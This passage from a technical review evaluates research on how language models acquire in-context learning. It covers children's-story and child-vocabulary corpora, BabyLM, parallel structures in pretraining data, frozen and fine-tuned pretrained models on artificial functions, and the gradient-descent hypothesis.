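Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated in-context learning from copying by changing the training loss. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the Pile. For one model, the loss excluded every token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same context. These are exactly the tokens that an induction head can predict, and they made up 32% of the data. This model was about two-thirds less accurate than the other at continuing a repeated random sequence. Its advantage at the 500th token over the 50th, the measure that Olsson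 and colleagues used, shrank during training.

The changed model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 five-shot tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no demonstration could share the test item's answer, the changed model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%, because part of the ordinary model's score had come from repeating labels in the prompt. The main results come from one training run per model, and both models are far larger than any trained on TinyStories. Even so, the results are a good reason not to infer few-shot ability from a falling loss or from successful copying.

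Models trained on TinyStories have the first ability. In one test prompt, Alice and Jack meet a girl who says her name is Jane and asks for theirs. A 33-million-parameter model with four layers had Alice introduce herself and Jack correctly. A 21-million-parameter model with one layer had Jack say he was Jane. The one-layer model got none of the context-tracking prompts right, although it completed some factual prompts correctly.

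The evidence on copying is thinner. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) used a name-picking task on TinyStories models with about 3 million parameters. After a sentence such as "Tom and Jane had a ball, and Tom gave it to", the model should pick "Jane" from the earlier text. Ferrao and colleagues chose the task because they expected this corpus to produce only fairly simple circuits. They studied how few connections inside the model the task needs, which doesn't tell us how reliably the model copies.

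Models trained on TinyStories-Instruct may use induction heads to copy from their instructions, though the evidence is indirect. At width 768, the grade for following instructions rose from 5.81 with one layer to 7.97 with two, and ten more layers added only 0.26. An induction head needs two layers, so such copying could explain the jump. A second layer has many other uses, but a test with repeated random tokens would be easy to run and would check for induction heads directly.

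Nobody seems to have published a test of the third ability, few-shot learning, in models trained on TinyStories. Eldan and Li's evidence is about story completion and instructions. The corpus is still a plausible testbed for few-shot learning.

### Web text with a child's vocabulary

The nearest published test uses a different corpus. For *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) wanted simple text written by people. They took a list of 21,036 words from transcripts of speech to children and searched SlimPajama, a large public corpus of web pages and books, for passages with at most 1.5% of their words outside the list. This gave 22 billion tokens, about half of them from books.

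They trained dozens of models with 1 to 165 million parameters. The two main ones, with 100 and 165 million, were trained on all 22 billion tokens. For testing, they used the same word list to filter the questions in eight standard benchmarks, so that unfamiliar words would not affect the results.

In zero-shot tests, the 165-million-parameter model averaged 64% on the simplified questions. Pythia-1B, which is six times larger and was trained on ordinary text, averaged 62% on the same questions and 61% on the full benchmarks. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that smaller models can show zero-shot ability when the language is simpler.

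The lead over Pythia is fragile, however, because it comes mostly from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 79% on it and Pythia-1B scored 50%. All eight models' scores on the simplified RTE are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests only about 14 questions passed the filter. Without RTE, the small model averages about 62% and Pythia-1B about 63%. Matching a model six times larger is still a good result, but weaker than the paper's headline comparison.

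The few-shot results are averages over seven of the benchmarks, all in simplified form:

| Model | No demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified text, 165 million | 62% | 56% | 56% | 54% | 54% |
| Simplified text, 100 million | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 59% | 57% | 57% | 58% | 60% |

Demonstrations didn't help the models trained on simplified text and lowered the larger one's score by up to 8 points. Muckatira and colleagues think these models are too small for few-shot learning, even in simple language.

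A child's vocabulary may prevent few-shot learning, but the failure to find it in this test is only weak evidence of that, because these benchmarks barely detect few-shot learning even in a model trained on ordinary text. Pythia-1B gained only a point from four demonstrations. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) found similarly small effects in models with around 2 billion parameters. Five demonstrations raised their accuracy by 2.1% on average and made almost no difference on PIQA, a test of physical common sense that Muckatira and colleagues also used.

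### BabyLM

BabyLM is a recurring competition to train the best language model on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may use 10 million or 100 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old has heard, with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. The standard corpus contains transcribed speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. People wrote or spoke all of this text, but not all of it is simple. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

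The competition's own scores provide little evidence about learning from a prompt, because none of the tasks in the 2023 round used demonstrations. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), entrants fine-tuned the model, which changes its weights, for 22 of the 39 tasks. The other 17 were zero-shot tests of grammar, in which the model has to give a correct sentence a higher probability than a faulty one.

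In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) ran a few-shot test on models they had built for the 2024 round. The models learn both by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They trained versions with different mixtures of these two objectives on 100 million words, then gave each version 20 labeled film reviews from SST-2 and a new review to classify. They repeated this with 20 random sets of demonstrations.

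Always giving the more common label would score 51.8%. The versions with mixed training scored 0.5 to 5.7 points higher. The version trained only on next-token prediction, as GPT-3 was, scored below 51.8%. Charpentier and Samuel see signs of in-context learning in the mixed versions.

The evidence for in-context learning is weak. They report no zero-shot score, so the demonstrations may have contributed nothing, and they did not test random or flipped labels, which are needed to distinguish recognizing a task from learning it. For their competition entries, they also mixed the BabyLM corpus in equal parts with two others, one of them educational web pages, to add facts and variety. The version trained like GPT-3, which is the most relevant one for a testbed, failed.

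In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) got much better results by training for the ability. They collected sentences that share an uncommon word, such as "ski", and replaced the word with a placeholder. Each training sequence contained five sentences that shared the same word, and the model predicted every token. The placeholder was the same for every word, so the model could learn its meaning only from the other sentences in the sequence. The model learned the rest of the language from sequences of unrelated sentences without placeholders.

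The test gave the model four example sentences for each of four new words and measured whether it could pick the word that belonged in another sentence. The model's answer was the word whose examples made that sentence most probable. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Training text | Trained from scratch | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (5.8 million tokens) | 72% | 71% |
| BabyLM, 10-million-word version (7.8 million tokens) | 77% | 78% |

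Llama-3 had no special training for the test and was given an invented word such as "dax" instead of the placeholder, which may have misled it. But the small models' scores are still impressive for models trained on less than 8 million tokens. Child-scale text evidently contains enough information for a model to learn how to use a new word from four examples. However, these models were trained on sequences laid out like the test, so it is unclear whether the ability would emerge from the same text in its natural order.

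### Why stories may not teach few-shot prompting

Hahn and Goyal found that in-context learning disappeared when they removed loops from their artificial scripts. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable experiment on real text in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases that follow a similar template in the same stretch of text, such as "the museum opened in 1911" and, some paragraphs later, "the library opened in 1934". Web text contains few lists of demonstrations but many such pairs, and each pair is a little like two examples of one task.

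To find them, Chen and colleagues used the idea that practice on one phrase should help with another of the same kind. They gave GPT-2 one training step on the earlier phrase and checked whether the last token of the later phrase became easier to predict:

strength = log p(last token | later phrase, after the step) − log p(last token | later phrase, before the step)

To save computation, they took each training step on 128 earlier phrases at once. They scored pairs throughout OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and selected the strongest, with cutoffs from 5% to 20%. In each selected pair, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the modified text.

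The test had nine simple tasks, among them changing a verb's tense, capitalizing a word and copying the input, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the models on text with the same number of random tokens replaced. In a further version, they replaced tokens that depend on distant text but aren't part of a parallel structure. The scores below are percentage points above chance, averaged over the nine tasks:

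| Model | Undamaged text | Random tokens replaced | Other long-range tokens replaced | Parallel structures replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 34.8 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.6 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38.7 | 41.2 | 37.6 | 24.0 |

Damaging parallel structures lowered accuracy by 51.1% relative to undamaged text, averaged over all four models, compared with 1.5% for damaging random tokens and 17.5% for damaging other long-range tokens. Exact repetition explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues left repeated phrases alone and damaged the remaining parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. Accuracy fell sharply even on the copying task, although the text still contained all of its repetitions.

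The models had mainly lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. They still had the skills that the tasks require, since after fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, GPT-2 Medium scored 53.9% with parallel structures damaged and 54.0% with random damage.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, GPT-2 could already learn from demonstrations before it saw the damaged text, and putting a random token exactly where a template predicts something else trains the model not to rely on templates. Chen and colleagues intended this unlearning because training from scratch was too expensive, but text that never had parallel structures might have a different effect. Second, the definition of parallel structures is nearly circular, since it selects phrases where learning from one example helps with the next. Hahn and Goyal's experiment with deleted instructions has neither problem, but it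 used artificial data, so the two results support each other quite well.

Chen and colleagues did not test TinyStories, so its lack of parallel structures is only a hypothesis, though a plausible one. The obvious templates in TinyStories repeat between stories rather than within them. Wu and Papyan note that over half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time". A model can store such a phrase in its weights, so it does not need to infer it from context. In GINC, by contrast, in-context learning depended on a rule that held throughout a document and differed between documents. Many two-paragraph stories are also shorter than 343 tokens, the average distance between the parallel phrases that Chen and colleagues found.

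Characters' names do follow the GINC pattern, since they stay the same within a story and change between stories. If the hypothesis is right, TinyStories should teach a model to keep track of names but not to infer a task from demonstrations. The completions Eldan and Li report match the first half of this prediction. But children's stories often repeat an episode with small changes, as when a character asks three animals for help in turn, and GPT-4 may have written many of these. One could check for them with the strength score above. A stronger test would be to request one set of stories with repeated episodes and another without, train a model on each, and prompt both models with tasks a child would know, such as giving the opposite of a word.

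A shortage of parallel structures might also explain the few-shot results of Muckatira and colleagues. Their filter ended a passage as soon as it contained too many unfamiliar words and kept passages as short as 32 tokens, so it probably broke up many of the longer patterns in the original text. They suggest instead that the models are too small, but that doesn't fit easily with the results for GPT-2 Small. With only 117 million parameters, GPT-2 Small scored 17.3 points above chance on the nine tasks when the parallel structures in its training text were intact, and 5.1 points when they were damaged. Size may still matter, because GPT-2 Small had easier tasks and many more demonstrations than the models trained on simplified text, but a model of about that size can learn simple tasks from a prompt.

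## The view that the testbed should start from a pretrained model

Training on child-scale corpora doesn't take much compute, but there is little evidence so far that it produces few-shot learning. A researcher can avoid this problem by starting with a network already trained on ordinary text, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, and giving it a controlled task. Supporters of this view keep the artificial functions of the toy regression task but use a pretrained model.

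A pretrained model's in-context learning emerges from pretraining rather than being trained for directly. The experimenter can still draw functions from a family so large that the pretraining text almost certainly doesn't contain the function in the prompt, and still knows how well the best possible learner would do. The approach also applies the theory to the models it is meant to explain.

Starting from a pretrained model has two drawbacks. As with any released model, the experimenter can't find out which part of the pretraining data produced its in-context learning ability. The main objection to the view is that if the experimenter trains the model on the controlled task, the resulting behavior may come from the new training rather than from pretraining.

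### What to train and how to enter the numbers

A language model reads tokens, while the toy task uses vectors, so the experimenter has to convert the vectors into a form the model can read. The simplest way is to write the numbers as text, but this spreads each input over several tokens, which the model must combine before it can compare inputs. The alternative is to replace the model's input layer with a new one that turns each input into a single vector. This makes the task easier, because an attention head can then compare two inputs directly.

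The experimenter also decides which weights to train. Training none of them gives the cleanest evidence about pretraining, but the model then has to work out an unfamiliar layout from the prompt alone. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested some models this way and trained new input and output layers for another. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, first tested untouched models and then trained low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices:

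W + L₁L₂

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter, the size they used, has less than 1% as many weights as W does. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3 and mention no adapters, so they probably updated all of its weights.

| Study | Pretrained model | Weights trained | Form of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
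| Bhattamishra and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA-2 | None | Bits as text |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | New input and output layers | One vector per input |
| Akata and colleagues | Qwen-3 | None, then low-rank adapters | Decimal numbers as text |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA-3 8B | Probably all | Integers as text |

Training more of the model's weights usually improves its performance on the task, but it also makes the result less informative about what the model learned from text.

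### Frozen GPT-2

In their 2023 experiments, Bhattamishra and colleagues used Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. A conjunction, for example, might return 1 only when bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0. With 28 bits there are over 22 trillion conjunctions, so a model has almost no chance of being tested on one it saw in training.

One experiment replaced the input and output layers of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with small feed-forward networks. The new input network turns a whole bit string into one vector, and the new output network turns GPT-2's final vector into a 0 or 1. Only these two networks were trained, on sequences of labeled bit strings, while everything between them stayed frozen. The new networks process each position separately, so only GPT-2's frozen attention heads can compare two inputs or carry a label from a demonstration to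 the test input.

The paper mainly compared frozen GPT-2 with nearest neighbor, a simple rule that gives a new input the label of the most similar earlier one. Frozen GPT-2 did somewhat better on conjunctions, and the result on disjunctions (which use "or" instead of "and") was almost the same. Frozen GPT-2 did much worse than transformers with all their weights trained on the task. In the paper's standard conjunction test, with 28 bits and 70 points, those transformers scored 100% and nearest neighbor scored 81.3%. Always guessing the more common label would score 69.9%.

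Since GPT-2's results were close to those of nearest neighbor, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested whether it could apply that rule exactly. Each prompt had 100 points. They labeled the first 20 at random and gave each of the other 80 the label of its nearest neighbor among those 20. Knowing common functions doesn't help here, because the 80 labels depend on the 20 random ones. Frozen GPT-2 predicted the 80 labels almost perfectly.

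To find the heads responsible, they also measured how much of each head's attention went to the label of the nearest neighbor when the model was about to predict a new label. In several runs, 8 to 10 heads gave that label more than half of their attention on average. These heads resemble induction heads, except that they match similar inputs rather than identical tokens. Han and colleagues propose that in-context learning works by a weighted vote, which would need heads of this kind.

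### The frozen-random control

Bhattamishra and colleagues repeated the procedure with a network of the same size and design, but with random frozen weights. They trained its input and output layers in the same way, and it did little better than chance.

Without the random-network control, GPT-2's success would be weak evidence about pretraining, because it might come from the transformer design and the newly trained layers. Even a random attention head mixes information from earlier positions. The new input network could perhaps learn to arrange its vectors so that this mixing produced useful answers, and the output network could learn to extract them. The random network's failure makes this unlikely, and Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms must come from pretraining on language.

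That conclusion is probably right, but the control doesn't rule out other explanations. Pretrained weights differ from random ones in their magnitudes and overall structure as well as in any specific mechanism, and long training on almost any data might make a network easier to steer through its inputs. A stricter control would shuffle the entries within each of GPT-2's weight matrices, which keeps their magnitudes but destroys what the matrices compute. Another would use a network pretrained on text with the words in random order.

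It is also unclear whether GPT-2 uses these heads for ordinary few-shot prompts. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave GPT-2 the same kind of task with the bits written as text, without further training, and it failed even with five bits. The frozen network evidently contains something useful for comparing inputs, but a text prompt didn't activate it. The trained input layer may produce vectors unlike any that text produces, so the experiment shows what the frozen weights can do with the right input but doesn't establish that GPT-2 does the same with text.

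The GPT-2 models that Chen and colleagues trained on damaged text could help close this gap. One could freeze the models trained on text with damaged parallel structures and those trained on randomly damaged text, then train new input and output layers for each. If frozen GPT-2's success depends on the same ability as few-shot prompting, the first group should do clearly worse than the second.

### Larger models without any training

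Much larger models did better with plain text. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B a short instruction to learn the underlying Boolean function, then a list of bit strings with their labels. The functions were conjunctions, majority votes and parities over strings of 5, 7 or 15 bits. On conjunctions and majority votes, all three models matched or beat nearest neighbor on strings of up to 7 bits, and GPT-4 was slightly better than nearest neighbor even at 15 bits. Among the LLaMA-2 models, accuracy rose gradually with size.

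They argue that the models must be learning from the prompt, since there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of 7 bits. That rules out memorized functions, but the models could still be copying labels from the prompt. There are only 32 strings of 5 bits and 128 of 7. If the inputs are uniformly random, the test string has already appeared with its label after 45 demonstrations about 76% of the time with 5 bits and 30% with 7. An ordinary induction head could answer those cases.

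Nearest neighbor benefits from the same repeats, so the comparison is fair, but a model could match it on short strings largely by copying. Repeats are very rare with 15 bits, so GPT-4's result there is the most informative. But its lead was small, and each OpenAI score is an average over only 100 functions, so its standard error can be up to 5 points.

These were the strongest models of 2023, and current ones would very likely do better. The results support starting from a pretrained model because they show that real language models can learn at least simple artificial rules from a text prompt, without having been trained to do so. Regression experiments on pretrained models with no further training suggest the same.

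### Fine-tuning LLaMA-3 on functions

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a pretrained model can combine functions it has practiced separately. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B for 10,000 steps on prompts with 19 demonstrations and a new input. The inputs were integers between −40 and 40. In one prompt the function is f(x) = −10|x|, so the demonstrations include (−7, −70) and (34, −340), and the correct answer for −31 is −310.

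The experiment compared fine-tuning on basic functions alone, such as absolute values and squares, with fine-tuning that also included a few combinations of these functions, such as one applied to the output of another. At test time, both models received demonstrations of combinations absent from their training.

The model trained only on basic functions couldn't fit the combinations, even with demonstrations of them in the prompt. The model whose training included a few combinations could fit others. Zhang and colleagues found the same for sums and products, and with the older LLaMA-2-7B. They conclude that pretraining on a huge amount of text isn't enough for a model to learn a new kind of combination from a prompt. In their view, a few combinations in the fine-tuning data activate knowledge that the model already has.

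The evidence for the LLaMA models consists mainly of plots comparing each model's fitted curve with the true function. There is no table of errors over many functions, so it is hard to say how large or consistent the difference is.

Figures are available for a much smaller transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, which Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on sine and cosine functions entered as vectors. After 30 to 39 demonstrations, its average squared error on sums of these functions was 0.049 when it had trained only on single functions and 0.0015 when it had also seen one type of sum. But the gap varied between experiments. The two errors were 0.0033 and 0.0027 in a follow-up with slightly different single functions, and 0.0041 and 0.00002 in another with a different type of sum in the training data. If the LLaMA results vary as much, a few curves could easily be misleading.

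The small transformer also weakens the claim that a few examples activate knowledge from pretraining, because it showed the same pattern as LLaMA-3 without any pretraining. The simpler explanation for both results is that the models learned from the extra training data that combinations are possible.

The experiments also don't show that pretraining made no difference. The small transformer differs from LLaMA-3 in size, in the functions it learned and in the form of its inputs, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining the way a frozen-random control does for GPT-2. A proper comparison would be with a randomly initialized copy of LLaMA-3, fine-tuned on the same integer prompts. It would also help to test LLaMA-3 on the combinations before any fine-tuning. Perhaps it could fit some of them at first, but 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on basic functions biased it toward those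 functions alone.

Zhang and colleagues tried a more practical version with LLaMA-2-7B, which had to call software tools to carry out requests. A model fine-tuned on requests that need one tool scored 24.1% on requests that need several, and 26.3% when given 16 demonstrations of such requests. A model fine-tuned on requests that need several tools scored 29.0% without demonstrations and 32.0% with them. The demonstrations helped both models by a similar amount, so the sharp failure in the curves didn't carry over to this task.

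### Qwen-3 and random functions

Akata and colleagues measured in-context learning in pretrained models before training them further. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how the correlation between two outputs depends on the distance between their inputs. With the squared exponential kernel, outputs at nearby inputs are almost equal, so the functions are very smooth. The Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged functions because the correlation starts to fall as soon as the inputs move apart. A second setting, the length scale, determines the distance over which outputs stay correlated.

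They used both kernels with length scales of 1 and 8, and functions of one to four variables. For each combination, they drew 200 functions, computed the outputs at 50 random inputs, and added noise. They then gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 input-output pairs as text and had them predict the next output.

Two baselines help show how good the models' predictions are. Gaussian process regression uses the demonstrations and the correct kernel, and should give close to the lowest possible error. Nearest neighbor copies the output of the closest earlier input. As the number of demonstrations grew, the Qwen-3 models' error generally approached that of Gaussian process regression and stayed well below that of nearest neighbor. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

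Beating nearest neighbor is weak evidence of learning, because always answering zero would do at least as well as nearest neighbor in the settings that Akata and colleagues give. The function and the noise have the same variance, 0.001, so always answering zero would give an average error of about 0.036. Nearest neighbor can't do better than that even with a demonstration at exactly the right input, because it copies that demonstration's noise. A perfect predictor would have an error of about 0.025. Only errors between 0.036 and 0.025 therefore show learning, so the important result is that the model approaches the performance of Gaussian process regression.

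The Gaussian process regression baseline is imperfect too. The language models had a lower error than it did with the short length scale and few demonstrations. No method can beat an optimal one on average, so the baseline was probably not quite optimal as run.

The results also depend heavily on the model family. Gemma-3 models did fairly well, but Llama-3.1-70B beat nearest neighbor only occasionally, and the Mistral models did very badly, the larger one worse than the smaller. By the calculation above, a model that can't beat nearest neighbor does worse than one that always answers zero. A theory of in-context learning tested only on Qwen-3 would look much better than the same theory tested on Mistral.

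### An apparent preference for rough functions

The demonstrations never determine the next output completely, so a model's predictions depend partly on what kinds of function it expects. Akata and colleagues tried to measure this expectation. For each prediction ŷ, they used a Gaussian process with a given kernel to compute a mean μ and a variance v for the next output, and then the log-likelihood of the model's answer:

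log-likelihood = −½ [ log(2πv) + (ŷ − μ)² / v ]

They averaged this over many predictions and took the kernel with the highest average to best describe the model's prior. For functions of one variable, the best kernel was Matérn ½, the roughest, and the worst was the squared exponential. This was surprising because people tend to expect smooth functions.

However, the method favors rough kernels regardless of the model's prior. A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty about the next output, so v is larger and errors reduce the likelihood less. Suppose that two kernels give the same mean and the model's answer is 0.1 away from it. The log-likelihood is about −3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.03 and about 0.9 with one of 0.1, so the method selects the kernel with the larger standard deviation.

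Akata and colleagues checked for this by applying the method to Gaussian processes with known kernels. Predictions made with the squared exponential kernel were also more likely under Matérn ½, so the method picked the wrong kernel. They then corrected it by adding the same extra variance to every kernel, which makes the differences in v matter less. After the correction, Qwen-3's predictions fitted smoother kernels better in some cases. Within the squared exponential family, they still fitted short length scales best, which is the remaining evidence that the models are biased toward less predictable functions. The claim that language models are biased toward rough functions is therefore unproven.

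### Shifting the model's expectations

Akata and colleagues next trained adapters on smooth functions, drawn with the squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 8. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to output the digits of the correct answer, with a reinforcement learning method. In the second method, the model generates several answers to each prompt and is rewarded for those closer to the truth. Both methods lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's error on new functions, toward that of Gaussian process regression.

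The supplement also gives average log-likelihoods after 2,000 steps, measured without the variance correction. The figures below use the kernel that produced the training functions. Values closer to zero mean the predictions fit that kernel better.

| Model | Test functions | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
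| Qwen-3 14B | Smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| Qwen-3 14B | Jagged | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

In the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning improved the fit on smooth functions but worsened it on jagged ones, while reinforcement learning improved both. Akata and colleagues see this as evidence that supervised fine-tuning memorizes the form of its training functions and that reinforcement learning generalizes better. The larger model changed much less under reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning slightly worsened its fit even on smooth functions.

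These changes may reflect more accurate answers rather than different expectations. The squared exponential kernel leaves the least uncertainty, so it penalizes errors most, and any training that makes answers more accurate will raise the likelihood under it. After either kind of training, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions became more likely under every kernel, which Akata and colleagues attribute mainly to less noisy answers. A model that had only learned to write its numbers with less noise would show much the same increase.

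### Whether fine-tuning reveals or installs

A fine-tuned model is a reasonable testbed for what pretraining produced if fine-tuning only makes an existing ability easier to use. If fine-tuning creates the ability, the model is closer to the toy regression transformer, except that it starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones.

Many researchers think that fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities a model already has from pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this the dominant view, supported by the finding that about 1,000 examples can be enough to make a model follow users' instructions well. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model to identify the right name in a sentence, which pretrained models already do well, strengthened the mechanisms it already used for that task.

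*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) cautions that the earlier findings may not apply to tasks that a model does badly at first. It reports that new circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a task) emerge when models are fine-tuned on such tasks. Artificial functions are often tasks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also used far more than 1,000 examples. They trained on 320,000 prompts (10,000 steps of 32 prompts each), which is plenty to teach a model something new.

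A poor score before fine-tuning doesn't settle the question. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical until training begins. They propose to measure how much a model absorbs from its training data that also helps on new data. For each training example, one takes the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtracts the final model's loss on new data, then adds up the differences:

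excess description length = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

If the loss starts 1 bit above its final level and drops to that level after 20 examples, the excess loss sums to at most about 20 bits. If it instead declines steadily over 10,000 examples, the sum is about 5,000 bits. A small total that soon stops growing would suggest that the model already had the ability, while a large one would suggest that the model had to learn it from the data. Donoway and colleagues add that models often learn the format of the answers first, which causes an early drop in loss unrelated to the ability. The instruction prompts of Zhang and colleagues probably cause such a drop because they require answers between special markers.

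### Fine-tuning can also damage in-context learning

Fine-tuning may also weaken the in-context learning that the experimenter wants to study. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyzes this mathematically in a single layer of simplified attention. The layer has a query-key matrix, which determines how strongly positions attend to each other, and a value matrix, which determines what information they pass on. The layer first learns linear regression from demonstrations, as in the toy task. Fine-tuning then teaches it one linear rule, y = θ₀·x, from prompts without demonstrations.

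If both matrices can change, the best solution for the new task ruins the old ability. With n demonstrations, the prediction works out to:

ŷ = θ₀·x̄ + ȳ/w

Here x̄ is the average of all inputs in the prompt, including the test input, ȳ is the average of the outputs (counting the missing one as zero), and w is some positive number. Without demonstrations, x̄ is the test input and the answer is right. Each demonstration reduces the test input's share of x̄, and with very many demonstrations both averages approach zero, so the model always answers zero. The model fails even when the demonstrations follow the rule it was fine-tuned on.

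Freezing the query-key matrix and training only the value matrix avoids most of the damage. The table gives the errors for inputs with five numbers, after subtracting the error due to noise. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1. The opposite rule is y = −θ₀·x.

| Training | Fine-tuned rule, no demonstrations | Fine-tuned rule, unlimited demonstrations | Opposite rule, unlimited demonstrations |
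|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matrices | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix, also with few-shot prompts | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the last row, fine-tuning also included few-shot prompts for the new rule. This removed the remaining few-shot error on that rule but quadrupled the error on the opposite rule. Zhang and colleagues likewise fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on few-shot prompts for some functions and tested it on others, so similar damage from fine-tuning could explain part of the model's failure on new combinations.

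A single simplified layer is very different from LLaMA-3, but Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer humanities questions without demonstrations, using the exam questions in MMLU. Full fine-tuning improved those answers but lowered accuracy with seven demonstrations, while training only the value matrices gave a similar improvement and preserved few-shot accuracy. Adding few-shot humanities prompts to the training raised few-shot accuracy on humanities questions but lowered it on science and mathematics questions. They treat the experiment only as supporting evidence because the model may already have been instruction-tuned.

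Low-rank adapters don't reliably prevent damage either. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about invented authors and measured the change in each model's average score on four general benchmarks. Standard fine-tuning lowered the average by 9.6 points in Qwen3-4B and 9.0 in Llama-3-8B, while adapters lowered it by 7.4 and 5.3. Reducing the size of the updates whenever the loss was high worked better, with changes of +0.1 and −1.2 points. The training method may therefore matter as much as the choice of weights to train, and anyone using an adapted model as a testbed should check that it still handles ordinary few-shot prompts.

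### Controls that would decide the question

The frozen GPT-2 experiment comes closest to showing that pretraining produced an ability, because the weights that move information between positions never changed and random weights failed. The fine-tuning studies need similar controls, most importantly a randomly initialized copy of the same model given the same fine-tuning. If that copy learns the functions about as quickly as the pretrained model, pretraining contributed little.

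Another control would separate learning the function from learning the format. Researchers could first fine-tune a model on prompts with the right layout and range of numbers but with outputs unrelated to the inputs. This would teach it how to answer without teaching it that the demonstrations are useful, so any improvement on real functions would come from an ability it already had. This training should be brief, because the random outputs might also teach the model to ignore demonstrations, as could happen in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

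Pretraining checkpoints would provide a more demanding test. Researchers could freeze each Pythia checkpoint, train new input and output layers for it, and compare its accuracy on artificial functions with its accuracy on ordinary few-shot prompts. If the two rise at the same point in pretraining, the artificial task probably depends on the ability that the theory is meant to explain. If accuracy on the functions rises much earlier, the task probably depends on something simpler, such as matching similar vectors.

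Researchers could disable the nearest-neighbor heads in the original GPT-2 and test it on ordinary few-shot prompts. If performance dropped much more than it did after disabling the same number of other heads, that would be direct evidence that the heads used in the artificial task also matter for GPT-2's normal behavior.

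## The view that only ordinary pretraining shows ordinary in-context learning

Even frozen GPT-2 needed new input and output layers trained on the test task. To rule out the effect of such training, researchers have to study language models exactly as pretraining leaves them. Shen and colleagues defend this position, arguing that a model trained for in-context learning, or one with hand-chosen weights, shows what a transformer can do, which may differ from what a model like LLaMA does.

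### What a transformer can do

Their main target is the hypothesis that in-context learning is gradient descent. They distinguish two versions of it:

1. For any weights that ordinary pretraining produces and any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.
2. For a given task, some transformer weights exist that make the two equivalent.

Toy regression experiments and hand-built weights support only the second claim. Similarly, knowing that a programmer can write a sorting program with any of a dozen methods doesn't tell us which method a particular spreadsheet uses.

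The best-known hand-built weights come from *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. One layer of simplified attention changes its predictions as if it had updated a linear rule W on N demonstrations:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

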